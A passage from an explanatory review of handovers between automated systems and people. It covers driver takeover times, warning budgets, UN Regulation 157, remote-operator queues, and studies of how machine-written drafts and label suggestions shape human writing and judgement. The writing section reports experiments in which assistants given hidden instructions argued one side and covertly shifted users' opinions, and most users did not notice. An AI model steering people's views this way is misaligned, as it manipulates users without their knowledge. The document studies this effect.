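| Feeling of having enough time | (−0.3%) | (−3.9%) |
| Feeling of risk | −13.0% | −25.9% |
| Satisfaction with own performance | −16.3% | −37.1% |
| Minimum time to collision | (+0.8%) | (−3.0%) |
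| Maximum steering angle | (−3.4%) | −10.0% |
| Maximum acceleration | (−0.7%) | −13.9% |
| Maximum braking | (−2.6%) | −13.1% |

Awareness helped predict how quickly drivers pressed the button and looked back at the road. It also improved the prediction of takeover time, but not significantly once the model included spare capacity. It did not significantly improve the prediction of any objective measure of driving quality. Drivers with little spare capacity steered, braked and accelerated more sharply. They also looked in the side mirrors more often and for longer, so frequent mirror checks may be a sign of difficulty as well as attention.

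Some of these relationships are close to circular. The best predictor of how soon drivers looked back at the road was how often they looked at the road. Drivers rated their own capability and the demands of the task after each takeover. Someone who has just braked hard will probably say the task was difficult, and someone who felt capable will be satisfied with her performance. The advantage of spare capacity over awareness is therefore probably smaller than it appears in the table.

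The experiment also does not show that understanding is unimportant. Participants knew in advance that the right response in all nine takeovers was to change lanes and pass the obstacle, so they had to find a gap but did not have to work out what kind of problem they were facing. Lu's participants had to choose a manoeuvre, and they often chose wrongly.

Other research is divided on whether greater awareness improves takeovers. Liang and colleagues cite two studies, by Agrawal and Peeta (2021) and by Jia, Huang and Du (2024), in which it did not reliably improve takeover quality, and one by van den Beukel and van der Voort (2013), in which drivers with more awareness took over safely more often. Until someone compares familiar with unfamiliar hazards in the same experiment, a tester should measure both awareness and driving quality, because an alert driver who presses the button promptly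 may still drive badly.

### Driving in the first minute

Drivers who were doing something else before the takeover tend to drive worse afterwards. McDonald and colleagues report that these drivers leave smaller margins to the car ahead, wander more in their lane and, in heavy traffic, crash more often. The effects are stronger when the driver was holding a device for the other task than when the device was mounted in the car. Distracted drivers are also more likely to brake than to steer around an obstacle.

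It is less clear why. These drivers may start late and have to make an emergency manoeuvre where a gentle one would have been enough. They may brake to gain time because they haven't decided what to do. They may also choose the wrong action, such as moving into a lane that is already occupied. The reason matters for design because a driver who starts late needs an earlier request, whereas one who chooses badly needs information about the traffic. McDonald and colleagues consider the question open and suggest fitting computer models of each explanation to the recorded driving to see which matches best.

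Some evidence suggests that lateness is a large part of the problem. Across the studies in the review, drivers responded to emergencies after automated driving much as manual drivers do, but later. The insurers' study only partly fits this pattern, because its distracted drivers checked their mirrors late but braked on time.

Steering can take much longer to settle than any of the takeover times in the previous section. In a 2014 simulator experiment by Merat and colleagues, summarised by McDonald and colleagues, drivers took about 10 to 15 seconds to resume control and about 40 seconds to stabilise it fully, during which a car at 120 km/h travels more than a kilometre. Lu also gives a range of up to 20 or 40 seconds, but cites the same experiment along with one from 1998, so this is not independent confirmation.

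Many experiments would miss such a long recovery. Liang and colleagues, for example, measured driving quality only up to the lane change. A driver might change lanes safely and still be steering unsteadily half a minute later. To detect this, a tester would have to keep recording for at least a minute and compare the result with the same person's ordinary driving.

### Failures without warning

All of this assumes that the car alerts the driver when they need to take over. In a silent failure, the automation stops working or reaches its limits without alerting the driver, perhaps because a sensor has misread the lane markings. The driver may need several seconds just to notice the problem.

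McDonald and colleagues found few studies that tested silent failures directly. The closest equivalent in the experiment by Merat and colleagues was a condition in which the automation switched off after the driver had looked away from the middle of the road for ten seconds. The recovery times of 10 to 15 and 40 seconds come from this condition. Drivers generally controlled the car less well in it than when the automation switched off at a fixed time. This may be because they were looking elsewhere or because a fixed time is easier to anticipate, and the comparison does not show which.

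Handing over more of the driving seems to make silent failures more dangerous. McDonald and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Strand and colleagues that compared adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance, with Level 2 automation, which also steers. Level 2 drivers are supposed to be ready for such failures, but when the automatic speed control failed completely, they more often passed the point of no return, which the researchers used as a substitute for a crash.

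Researchers testing silent failures also have to avoid promising participants a warning. Kuehn and colleagues told their participants that the car would recognise every situation it couldn't handle, and in the simulator it always did. That was reasonable for measuring responses to a takeover request, but it gave the drivers no reason to watch for problems the car had missed.

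## Deciding when to hand over, for how long and with what warning

People perform worst just after they take control, and whoever designs a handover has to plan around that.

### Whether to hand over at all

A deferral is worthwhile only if the person, in whatever state she is in when she receives control, does better than the machine would have. An experienced driver who normally handles roadworks far better than the car may handle them worse in the first five seconds after watching a film. Cohen and colleagues' imitator does not account for whether the demonstrator has been following the work or is busy with something else.

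Carmakers can avoid requested takeovers either by making the driver supervise throughout (Level 2) or by building a car that never needs her (Level 4). Stellantis, like Mercedes-Benz and BMW, has left Level 3. It declared its system ready in February 2025 but has since shelved it because of cost, technical difficulty and uncertain demand, 快科技 reported in August 2026. Analysts at Mobility Global, cited in that report, blame the narrow conditions in which Level 3 works, its price and how seldom drivers use it. A Level 3 manufacturer also takes on part of the responsibility for the driving, so it must spend more on checking rare situations.

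Mercedes-Benz is also removing Level 3 from its new cars in the United States, according to Auto24's *Mercedes-Benz раптово відмовився від просунутого автопілота у нових авто в США* (2026), which forecasts fully autonomous cars no earlier than 2030. Padeanu reports that BMW is still developing its system. These decisions were largely commercial, so they are weak evidence about whether takeovers are safe.

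### How early to warn

The time budget has to cover both the takeover and the manoeuvre that follows. Researchers commonly give distracted drivers 7 seconds, but recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds across the experiments that Liang and colleagues compare.

Drivers given a longer time budget take over more slowly but better, because they use only a little of the extra time before they act. The rest lets them look around and then steer gently. In *Your Interface, Your Control*, Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) gave 37 people in a simulator budgets of 4, 8 and 12 seconds. On average, participants took over with 1.3, 4.6 and 8.3 seconds to spare, having used 2.7, 3.4 and 3.7 seconds. Tripling the budget slowed the takeover by one second and left seven more seconds to spare.

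The participants found the shortest budget more hurried than the longest, but they did not drive measurably better with more time, perhaps because they saw no hazard on the road. The benefit is much clearer when drivers must avoid an obstacle. Tanshi and Söffker (2024), in *A quantitative model of takeover request time budget for conditionally automated driving*, tested 83 drivers aged 20 to 35 in three simulated situations, one of which was approaching a stationary car on a highway at 130 km/h. Drivers who always had seven seconds had no accidents, while two other groups, with four to six seconds, had nine accidents in total. More than 60 per cent of the drivers in those two groups also failed to complete a right turn at a country junction, compared with under 5 per cent of the seven-second group.

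Liang and colleagues expect the benefit of a longer time budget to peak and then slowly decline. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm, and the eight-second warning confused some drivers in the Stanford experiment. But there is much less evidence that a budget can be too long than that it can be too short. In eight of the eleven experiments that Liang and colleagues list, the recommended budget is at least as long as the longest one tested. In another study they cite, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

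The same weakness affects their estimate of the buffer, the time that should remain after the driver has taken over. They subtracted the typical takeover time from the recommended budget in ten experiments and found an average buffer of 6.0 seconds and an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Since most of those recommendations were the longest budgets tested, six seconds is not necessarily the best buffer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), whom they cite, compared buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds directly and found that 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions within the limit they had set.

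A designer also has to choose which takeover time to add the buffer to. In the earlier lognormal example, adding a 4-second buffer to the mean of 3 seconds gives the customary 7 seconds. Adding the same buffer to 8.1 seconds, the time within which 99 per cent of those drivers had taken over, gives about 12 seconds.

Even 12 seconds may be too short for drivers to regain full awareness. The British Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) reviews earlier research and gives a range of about 3 to 20 seconds. The low end is misleading because it comes from Eriksson and Stanton's average time for taking control, and the estimates for regaining awareness are longer. Participants in Coster's 2015 simulator study needed about 12 seconds to feel secure enough to drive, and those in Lu's experiment who had to judge the speed of other cars needed 20 or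 more.

A car could also calculate a budget for each occasion. Tanshi and Söffker propose a formula that adds up the following times:

- up to 0.3 seconds to notice the request
- 1 to 2 seconds to decide and move, depending on driving experience
- 1.9 seconds for each other road user involved
- 0.2 seconds for each junction
- further allowances for speed and for the activity the driver has to leave

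The formula then subtracts an amount for practice. For an inexperienced driver with a stationary car ahead and another car approaching from behind, the notice, decision and road-user terms come to 0.3 + 2 + (2 × 1.9) = 6.1 seconds. The remaining terms must add 0.9 seconds, because Tanshi and Söffker set the unknown coefficients so that the total would be seven. The formula therefore needs testing in situations that were not used to set its coefficients.

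Liang and colleagues consider the traffic around the car, the state of the automation and the driver's contact with the wheel and pedals to be well-validated predictors of takeover time. Measures such as heart rate have less evidence behind them and are sensitive to noise.

The car can't warn of a problem before detecting it, however good the prediction. To give the driver a 12-second budget at 130 km/h, it must detect the problem 433 metres ahead. A map shows a motorway exit many kilometres ahead, but the sensors may not detect debris in the lane until it is much closer.

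### What to tell the person

The driver has to notice a takeover request while looking elsewhere. In a second simulator study, Gomaa and colleagues showed 29 people takeover requests either on a head-up display, in the line of sight to the road, or on a tablet to the right of the steering wheel. Participants missed 3 of about 116 requests on the head-up display and 15 of a similar number on the tablet. They also steered more steadily after requests on the head-up display.

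If each missed request counts as a seven-second response, the head-up display shortened response times by 0.75 seconds in the simpler, urban surroundings but made no significant difference in the harder, rural ones. Yet Gomaa and colleagues suggest short budgets and head-down displays for hazardous events in simple surroundings, where their results most favour the head-up display. They did not test a system that adapts in this way, and a designer shouldn't adopt the rule without testing it.

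The request can also show where the danger is. One of Tanshi and Söffker's two groups with short time budgets saw a picture on a head-up display showing where the hazard was. This group had two accidents, and the group without the picture had seven. But its average takeover times were 0.7 to 1.4 seconds longer, probably because participants spent time looking at the picture. Tanshi and Söffker therefore recommend adding the reading time to the budget. Nine accidents are too few to measure the benefit precisely, but a tester who recorded only takeover time would have rejected a display that may prevent crashes.

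Some systems keep the driver informed before any takeover request. Tanshi and Söffker cite a study in which a voice assistant that continually described the traffic raised the chance of a timely takeover by 39 per cent. The disadvantage is that constant narration would distract a driver who is trying to read.

The Department for Transport's report also describes an experiment with 97 people in simulators at University College London (UCL) and Loughborough University. The car requested a takeover when roadworks lay ahead or a traffic jam had cleared. Participants then looked mainly at the road and the speedometer, sometimes at the car's display, and seldom at the mirrors. About 17 per cent at UCL and 10 per cent at Loughborough failed to reach the appropriate speed within 30 seconds, which suggests that they hadn't understood why they had to take over. The report recommends that the car give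 the reason, and a short one such as "roadworks, 50 mph" would take little time to read.

By analogy, a program that stops halfway through a letter could show the sales representative what information is missing, such as whether she offers compensation for late deliveries. If it shows only a blinking cursor, she has to work out what is missing from the draft.

A good request should also help people stop what they were doing. Many participants in the British experiment started driving while a film or game was still running on a phone. UN Regulation 157 on automated lane-keeping systems, as reproduced by MarkLines, requires the car to suspend other activities on its own screens as soon as it issues a request, but this does not stop whatever is running on the driver's phone.

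Asking people to confirm that they are ready may help get them to put a phone away. At UCL, participants took over by using the wheel or pedals, and only 12 per cent fully stopped using a handheld phone and put it away. At Loughborough, they had to say "Ready to drive" before a researcher gave them control, and 83 per cent put the phone away. Average takeover times with the phone were 4.6 seconds at UCL and 5.3 seconds at Loughborough. The sites used different simulators, and the Loughborough group was much smaller, so the spoken confirmation may account for only part of the difference. Both methods could easily be tested at one site.

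### How long to leave the person in control

Once a person has taken over, the designer has to decide when the machine may resume. A short handover takes less of the person's time, but it may end before they have begun to perform well.

Suppose a machine errs on 4 per cent of its steps, and a person who takes over errs with probability 0.01 + 0.09 exp(−*k*/5), where *k* is the number of steps since the takeover. Her error rate is 10 per cent on the first step, when *k* is 0, and falls towards 1 per cent as she gets used to the task. Over a handover of *n* steps, her expected number of errors is 0.01*n* + 0.09(1 − exp(−*n*/5))/(1 − exp(−1/5)). These figures are invented, but researchers find a similar pattern of poor performance followed by recovery in driving.

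| Length of handover | Person's average error rate | Person's expected errors | Machine's expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10.0% | 0.100 | 0.040 |
| 6 steps | 6.8% | 0.407 | 0.240 |
| 10 steps | 5.3% | 0.529 | 0.400 |
| 16 steps | 4.0% | 0.636 | 0.640 |
| 30 steps | 2.7% | 0.795 | 1.200 |

The person is more reliable than the machine from the seventh step of a handover. But by then she has already made more errors than the machine would have, so she does better overall only if the handover lasts 16 steps or more. The worst time to return control is after the sixth step, just before she becomes more reliable.

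A real system would defer on steps that were unusually hard for it. If the machine had a 30 per cent chance of error on one such step, handing over that step alone would be worthwhile, since the person's chance of error is 10 per cent. If the steps after it were easy, the machine should either resume at once or leave the person in control for at least 14 steps in total, because any length in between would produce more errors than a one-step handover.

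Hard steps may also come close together. Suppose every other step in a run of ten is hard, and the machine hands over only those five. If the person starts afresh each time, she makes 5 × 0.10 = 0.5 errors on average and the machine makes 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 on the easy steps, for a total of 0.7. If she instead takes over once and does all ten steps, she does twice as much work, but the total falls to 0.53. The comparison exaggerates the benefit somewhat, because she wouldn't forget everything during a gap of one step.

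*LazyDAgger*, a 2021 method for training robots by Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, makes a similar trade. The robot hands control to a human supervisor when a classifier predicts that the robot's action would differ from hers by more than a set threshold. It resumes only when the difference has fallen below a second, lower threshold. The gap between the thresholds makes control change hands less often, though the supervisor may have to choose more actions. In simulations of three control tasks, LazyDAgger made 60 per cent fewer switches on average than SafeDAgger, an earlier method it builds on.

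How long a person should keep control after a handover depends on how quickly people recover, which a designer has to measure for each task. In the experiment by Merat and colleagues, drivers needed about 40 seconds to stabilise their control of the car. If the car took control back after 15 seconds, the driver's steering and speed control would be mostly unsteady during that time, and she would have to go through the same recovery at the next request.

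### When nobody responds

A system also needs a fallback that it can carry out safely without the person. Regulation 157 sets the minimum for cars with automated lane keeping. According to the United Nations, it came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties. The Department for Transport explains that the driver has at least ten seconds to respond to a request to take over, and the car must keep driving in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre" that brings it to a safe stop. A critical fault in the system or the vehicle also triggers this manoeuvre. When a handover is foreseeable, for instance at a motorway exit, the car must issue the request early enough to stop before that point if nobody responds.

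The ten seconds are therefore a minimum wait before the car starts to stop. The driver may not be ready by then, and the car still isn't allowed to hit anything in the meantime, because the regulation requires the system to manage all situations, including failures, for as long as it is active. The driver can override it at any time.

The original regulation limited these systems to 60 km/h, the figure the British report still gives. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, amendments in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules on lane changes and the minimum risk manoeuvre, and a UN working party sent a further supplement for a vote in June 2026. In ten seconds, a car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. Stopping in the lane is also much more dangerous when the cars behind are travelling at 130 km/h than in a traffic jam.

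Ten seconds is enough for most people to take control but not for everyone. Average takeover times in the British experiment were mostly between 3 and 5 seconds, but individual times ranged from 0.7 to 24.4 seconds. Some of those who took longer than ten seconds were carefully putting away what they had been using. Participants had been told to take over when they felt ready and safe, with no mention of a ten-second limit, so the experiment can't show how many drivers would miss a deadline they knew about. But the long times show that a car may start braking while a conscientious driver is still preparing to take over, so the designer has to make sure the driver can take control safely during the stop.

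After a crash, the driver and the manufacturer may disagree about whether the driver had too little time to take over or was negligent. Liang and colleagues expect such disputes to depend on event recorders and call for a standard way to interpret the logs.

The letter-writing program has a much easier fallback. It can save the draft without sending it, so the client waits longer but receives nothing wrong. A program whose fallback does so little harm can defer more often than a car on a motorway can.

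### When one person serves many machines

Robotaxis are spreading (Autohaus, *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*). They have no driver to take over, but they may request help from a remote operator who serves many vehicles. The wait for help then includes time in a queue as well as the operator's own takeover time.

The average wait for an operator grows faster than the number of vehicles. Suppose each vehicle requests help at random, every 20 minutes on average, and an operator takes 30 seconds on average to handle a request. With 20 vehicles, the operator is busy half the time. If handling times are exponentially distributed, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait as *s*ρ/(1 − ρ), where *s* is the average handling time and ρ is the share of time the operator is busy.

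| Vehicles per operator | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 30 s |
| 30 | 75% | 90 s |
| 36 | 90% | 270 s |

With 40 vehicles, requests would arrive as fast as the operator could deal with them, and the formula gives no finite wait. In practice, the queue would have a limit, because a vehicle that is already waiting doesn't send another request. Two operators who share 40 vehicles are each busy half the time, as one operator with 20 would be, but the average wait falls from 30 seconds to 10 because one can often help while the other is occupied.

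Even the shortest of these waits uses up a ten-second time budget before the operator has looked at the scene. A remote operator therefore can't be the fallback for a moving car that will soon reach its limits. The car must be able to slow down or stop safely by itself and wait.

The formula also assumes that vehicles run into trouble independently. If all 20 of a single operator's vehicles requested help at once, the average wait would be nearly five minutes and the last vehicle would wait nine and a half.

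In December 2025, a power cut put traffic lights out of action across much of San Francisco. Waymo, which runs robotaxis there, says its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm their choice. According to the company, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but requests for confirmation spiked. Some cars had to wait for a response, which added to the congestion. The worker answers a question and the car does the driving, so these were not full takeovers, but a queue of requests delays cars just as a queue of takeovers would.

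Adding operators would have shortened the wait, but a company would have to pay them on ordinary days too. Waymo chose instead to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out.

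## Measuring how a machine-written beginning changes what people write next

Taking over a letter that a program has half written differs from taking over a moving car because the text already contains ideas. The person who finishes the letter may adopt those ideas without having chosen them, as the sales representative did when she offered a discount because the draft had promised something.

Most of the relevant experiments test a program that suggests words or answers for people to accept or ignore, which is slightly different from a takeover. They show fairly clearly that suggestions change what people write, but how far this applies to takeovers is much less certain.

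### An assistant with an opinion

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant built on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to one group that social media is good for society and to the other that it is bad.

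Another 500 people then judged the opinion in each sentence. People who wrote alone argued that social media is good in 28 per cent of their sentences and bad in 38 per cent. Those with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the assistant must have caused most of this difference.

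Laziness explains part of the shift in opinion. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), the assistants shifted the written opinion by 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Participants chose their own pace, so the slower writers may have cared more. Yet people with an assistant wrote 63 per cent of their sentences by themselves and accepted only 11.5 per cent whole from the assistant.

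Few participants noticed the influence. Among those whose view the assistant contradicted, 30 per cent noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced and about 20 per cent thought it had affected their argument.

### Judging ideas instead of having them

The 2023 experiment left open how an assistant could influence people who typed most of the words themselves. To study this, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an opinionated assistant. They replayed each session and paused it to ask what the person had been thinking. They also analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, including 462 by people who wrote alone. The figures from these logs are therefore not an independent replication.

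The interviewees described three steps. First, a suggestion caught their attention, often before they had worked out what they wanted to say. "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one of them recalled. They then asked themselves whether they agreed with it, which took less effort than coming up with a point of their own. Some accepted sentences merely because nothing in them contradicted what they had planned. Finally, they reworded the suggestion or added an example from their own lives, usually keeping the original idea. Bhat and colleagues call this "reactive writing", because writers judge and elaborate on suggestions instead of generating ideas.

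This also explains why the writers felt in control. They could reject or change any suggestion, and often did, but they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant suggested. One person had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media. The assistant kept suggesting points about fake news, harassment and mental health, and the writer accepted them because they "weren't wrong". Rejected suggestions could still affect what people wrote about. Two people who disagreed with the assistant felt moved to argue against it.

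People who watch a replay may invent reasons for what they did, so the logs are a useful check. Participants with an assistant had suggestions on the screen for about 110 seconds of a roughly 250-second session. Bhat and colleagues estimate from the pauses of people who wrote alone that suggestions would have been visible for only 72 seconds if nobody had stopped to read them. The difference of about 40 seconds is a low estimate of the time spent judging suggestions. Participants took 31 per cent of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5 per cent sooner.

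To trace the ideas, the researchers had a language model sort the suggestions and the essays into 20 topics. The table shows how strongly the topics of the suggestions predicted the topics of the essays, for the full essays and after removing everything participants had accepted from the assistant.

| Measure | Whole essay | Only what participants typed |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in topic frequency that the suggestions account for | 85% | 51% |
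| Rise in a topic's share of the text when its share of suggestions rises by 1 percentage point | 0.64 points | 0.24 points |
| Additional words on a topic for each suggestion about it | 4.43 | 1.95 |
| Odds that a topic appears, if the participant saw at least one suggestion about it | 3.97 times as high | 1.65 times as high |

Addiction and distraction accounted for 18.6 per cent of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5 per cent of the text in essays by participants who used it.

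These correlations probably exaggerate the assistant's effect. The assistant continued whatever was already on the page, so a person who had begun to write about addiction would get suggestions about addiction. This affects the last two rows most, since they compare individual participants. Bhat and colleagues describe the work as "not strictly causal". Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids the problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. But that comparison covers whole essays, including suggestions they accepted, so the evidence is weaker for the words people typed themselves, which matter most in a takeover.

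### Opinions that change with the text

In the 2023 experiment, 45 per cent of people who had used the favourable assistant said afterwards that social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and her colleagues followed this up in two experiments with 2,582 people (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

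In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. An assistant that favoured the tests shifted their opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing without it, and their opinions moved less. Weeks before the second experiment, the researchers measured 1,097 people's opinions on subjects such as fracking and the death penalty. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant moved towards its side, while those of people who wrote alone did not change.

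Warning people that the assistant was biased made no difference, whether before or after they wrote. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said "Nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30 per cent of people in the first experiment who accepted none of the suggested words. If that carries over to takeovers, a representative who deletes the program's draft and starts again may still write a different letter from the one she would have written without seeing the draft. This result should be treated with some caution because these people chose to accept nothing and may have differed from the rest in other ways.

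### Annotators who see a proposed label

Annotators sort texts into categories, often to produce training data, and a program can suggest a category before they choose. This task is closer to imitation learning than essay writing is, because the annotator's choice becomes a label.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 annotators online. In the main experiment, annotators marked which of 20 themes applied to each of 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. Five people read each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Without suggestions, the majority chose 40 per cent of the themes that the language model GPT-4 had picked. When annotators saw GPT-4's choices first, this rose to 81–87 per cent, depending on how the screen presented them.

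The suggestions also changed the overall picture of the conversations. Unassisted annotators applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, while those who saw suggestions applied it to 19. Unanimous agreement with GPT-4's choices rose from 8 per cent to 38 per cent when the screen highlighted those choices in advance. A researcher who treated agreement between annotators as a sign of quality would have been misled, since the annotators agreed partly because they had all seen the same suggestions.

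GPT-4 also appeared to become more accurate, although its answers were the same in both comparisons. Accuracy was measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds. Its average F1 was 0.47 against the unassisted majorities and 0.79 against the assisted ones.

The task has no agreed right answers, so the experiment can't show which set of labels was better. With 20 themes to consider, people working alone may have overlooked some that GPT-4 reminded them of. Annotators were no faster with suggestions and failed simple comprehension checks about as often, which is some evidence that they were still reading.

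*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) concludes, more reassuringly, that students remained critical when given label suggestions. The two groups in the study accepted 68 to 73 per cent of the suggestions and corrected many of the rest. But an acceptance rate doesn't measure influence, because a student who accepts a suggestion might have chosen that label anyway.

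One way around this is to record people's answers before they see the machine's. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. They changed it in about 33 per cent of the trials in which the system disagreed and 0.3 per cent of those in which it agreed. Participants usually kept their answers even when the system disagreed, but they had committed to an answer before seeing the system's, and someone taking over a letter that a machine began has not.

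### From suggestions to takeovers

All of these people could ignore what the machine wrote. In a takeover, the person continues text that is already part of the work, which could make the machine's influence stronger. The writers in the 2026 interviews could dismiss a suggestion by continuing to type. Almost any way of finishing "we would like to offer you" is an offer, so the representative has to delete those words if she doesn't want to make one.

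A machine-written beginning could also influence the representative less than suggestions do. An assistant keeps interrupting her with suggestions, while a program that has handed over adds nothing more, so she can take as long as she likes to form her own ideas. Nobody can infer the size of a takeover's effect from the effect of suggestions.

In *Can Robot Narrative Complexity Influence Human Production and Engagement in Collaborative Storytelling?*, Calabrese, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) studied a task that is closer to a takeover. The humanoid robot iCub began a story about a picture, the participant continued it aloud, and the robot finished it. Each of the 37 people in the analysis did this four times with simple narration and four times with more complex narration.

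After the complex openings, participants spoke an average of 24.1 words instead of 20.7. They also scored 4.9 instead of 4.1 out of 15 on a scale of linguistic richness, which counts features such as adverbs and subordinate clauses. The robot itself spoke about three times as much in the complex stories, so people matched only a small part of the change. Only about half of the participants thought they had contributed more in one condition than in the other. The experiment shows that a machine's opening can affect the length and grammar of what people add, but these measures do not cover what happens in the story. The experiment also had no group that continued their own openings or another person's.

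Other storytelling research suggests that people keep a good deal of independence. In *Alignment, Exploration, and Novelty in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), people took turns with a language model, and mainly the model adjusted its emotional tone to match its partner's. The people covered a wider range of content and introduced more new ideas than two models writing together, but they may still have been less inventive than they would have been alone. In *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026), people and one of four models alternated turns of about 25 to 30 words to produce 91 stories. After the opening turn, each human turn is something like a very short takeover, but the stories can't show what the same people would have written without the machine.

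The design of *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) allows a better comparison. Stories passed through six stages, including planning, writing and revising. People handled every stage of some stories, while others had a person at one stage and AI at the rest. Comparing people who wrote from a human plan with people who wrote from an AI plan would show how much the source of the plan matters. It would not separate the effects of the plan's content from those of the writers' beliefs about its author. A plan is also easier to depart from than a half-finished sentence.

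### An experiment with four groups

To isolate the effect of a takeover, an experiment needs people to continue the same kind of text from different openings. Suppose each participant first answers several customer complaints from start to finish, which shows the researchers how that person usually replies. Everyone then receives a new complaint, with the same facts about the client and the company's policy, and continues a letter whose first two sentences are already written. The researchers assign participants at random to one of four groups.

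| Group | Who wrote the opening | Who participants think wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Own | The participant | The participant |
| Other person | Someone in the "own" group | Another person |
| Machine, disclosed | A language model | A language model |
| Machine, disguised | A language model | Another person |

Participants who write their own opening should then pause for about as long as the others take to read theirs. Otherwise, a difference between the groups might be due to the interruption. Both machine groups should see the same openings.

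Comparing "own" with "other person" shows the effect of continuing something one didn't write. "Other person" and "machine, disguised" differ only in the text, since both groups believe a person wrote it, so comparing them shows whether machine-written openings affect people differently from human-written ones. The two machine groups differ only in what participants believe, so comparing them shows the effect of disclosure. Comparing "own" with "machine, disclosed" gives the total effect in a product that tells users a machine wrote the draft. Designers need this figure most, and the other comparisons help to explain it.

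Telling participants that a machine wrote the beginning will probably make little difference. Schroeder and colleagues told one group of annotators that the suggestions came from AI, and that group followed the suggestions about as closely as the others did. Detecting a small difference takes many participants. If 25 per cent of letters in one group and 40 per cent in another offer a discount, a study needs about 150 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the second figure is only 30 per cent, the study needs about 1,250 per group.

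The disguised group involves deception, so the researchers would have to tell participants the truth afterwards. They could also add a group that continues a person's opening labelled as machine-written, to test whether the label matters more for one kind of opening than the other.

Parts of this design have precedents. In *Conveying the Predicted Future to Users* (2023), people continued a story after seeing plot ideas from either a human author or a language model. The researchers blurred the ideas until participants clicked on them, to discourage copying. However, the machine's text served as inspiration rather than as the beginning of the participant's own work.

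### Measuring the difference in content

Group averages can hide a large effect. Suppose half of all representatives always offer compensation and half never do. In the "own" group, half of the letters contain an offer. The "other person" group receives openings from the same mixture of people, so if everyone follows the opening, half of its letters contain an offer too. The averages are identical, yet half of the participants in the "other person" group have abandoned their usual practice.

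Researchers should therefore compare each letter with the same person's earlier ones. People's writing varies even without a machine's opening, so the "own" group supplies the baseline. If 10 per cent of that group's letters depart from the writer's usual practice and 40 per cent do so after a machine's opening, the opening probably accounts for the additional 30 percentage points.

It also helps to decide in advance which choices count as content. Readers who don't know which group wrote each letter could look only at the words the participant added and record whether the letter mainly gives an explanation, a discount or a refund. The distance between two groups is then half the sum of the absolute differences between their percentages in each category.

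| Main content | Own opening | Machine's opening | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 60% | 30% | 30 |
| Discount | 25% | 55% | 30 |
| Refund | 15% | 15% | 0 |

The differences add up to 60, so the distance is 30 percentage points. At least 30 letters in every 100 would have to change category to make the two groups match. Even two random halves of one group would differ a little, so the researchers should shuffle the group labels many times and check how often chance alone produces a distance at least that large.

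This measure also detects people who react against the opening. If the draft leads some writers to make more generous offers and others to refuse to offer anything, the average offer may stay the same while the distance grows.

Software that scores similarity of meaning can detect borrowed ideas even when the wording is different. Roemmele (2021), in *Inspiration through Observation*, used this approach with people who had to build a sentence around three given words. They wrote two sentences alone, saw five examples from a language model, and then wrote two more. In the letter experiment, each continuation will have some similarity to its opening because both concern the same late delivery. A fair test would compare each continuation with its own opening and with a different opening written for the same complaint.

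Counting edits is less informative. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) sorts changes to a draft into expansion, pruning, restructuring and substitution. In one comparison, college-level participants made these four kinds of change in similar proportions whether the first draft came from AI or from a person. These categories don't capture what a change says, so adding a sentence that offers a refund and adding one that makes an excuse both count as expansion.

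### Influence or sensible cooperation

A person who continues someone else's letter ought to make the ending fit the beginning. If the opening is good, following it is ordinary cooperation, and calling the result a bias seems unfair. The opening may also contain useful information, or suggest how the program's designer wants such letters to end.

Some evidence supports this view. In Roemmele's study, readers found sentences more intriguing when the writers had seen the machine's examples, and more so when the writers had borrowed more of the examples' meaning. The writers always saw the examples before their second attempt, though, so practice may have helped. Participants who told stories with iCub rated the complex stories 8.1 out of 10 for enjoyment on average, and the simple ones 7.3.

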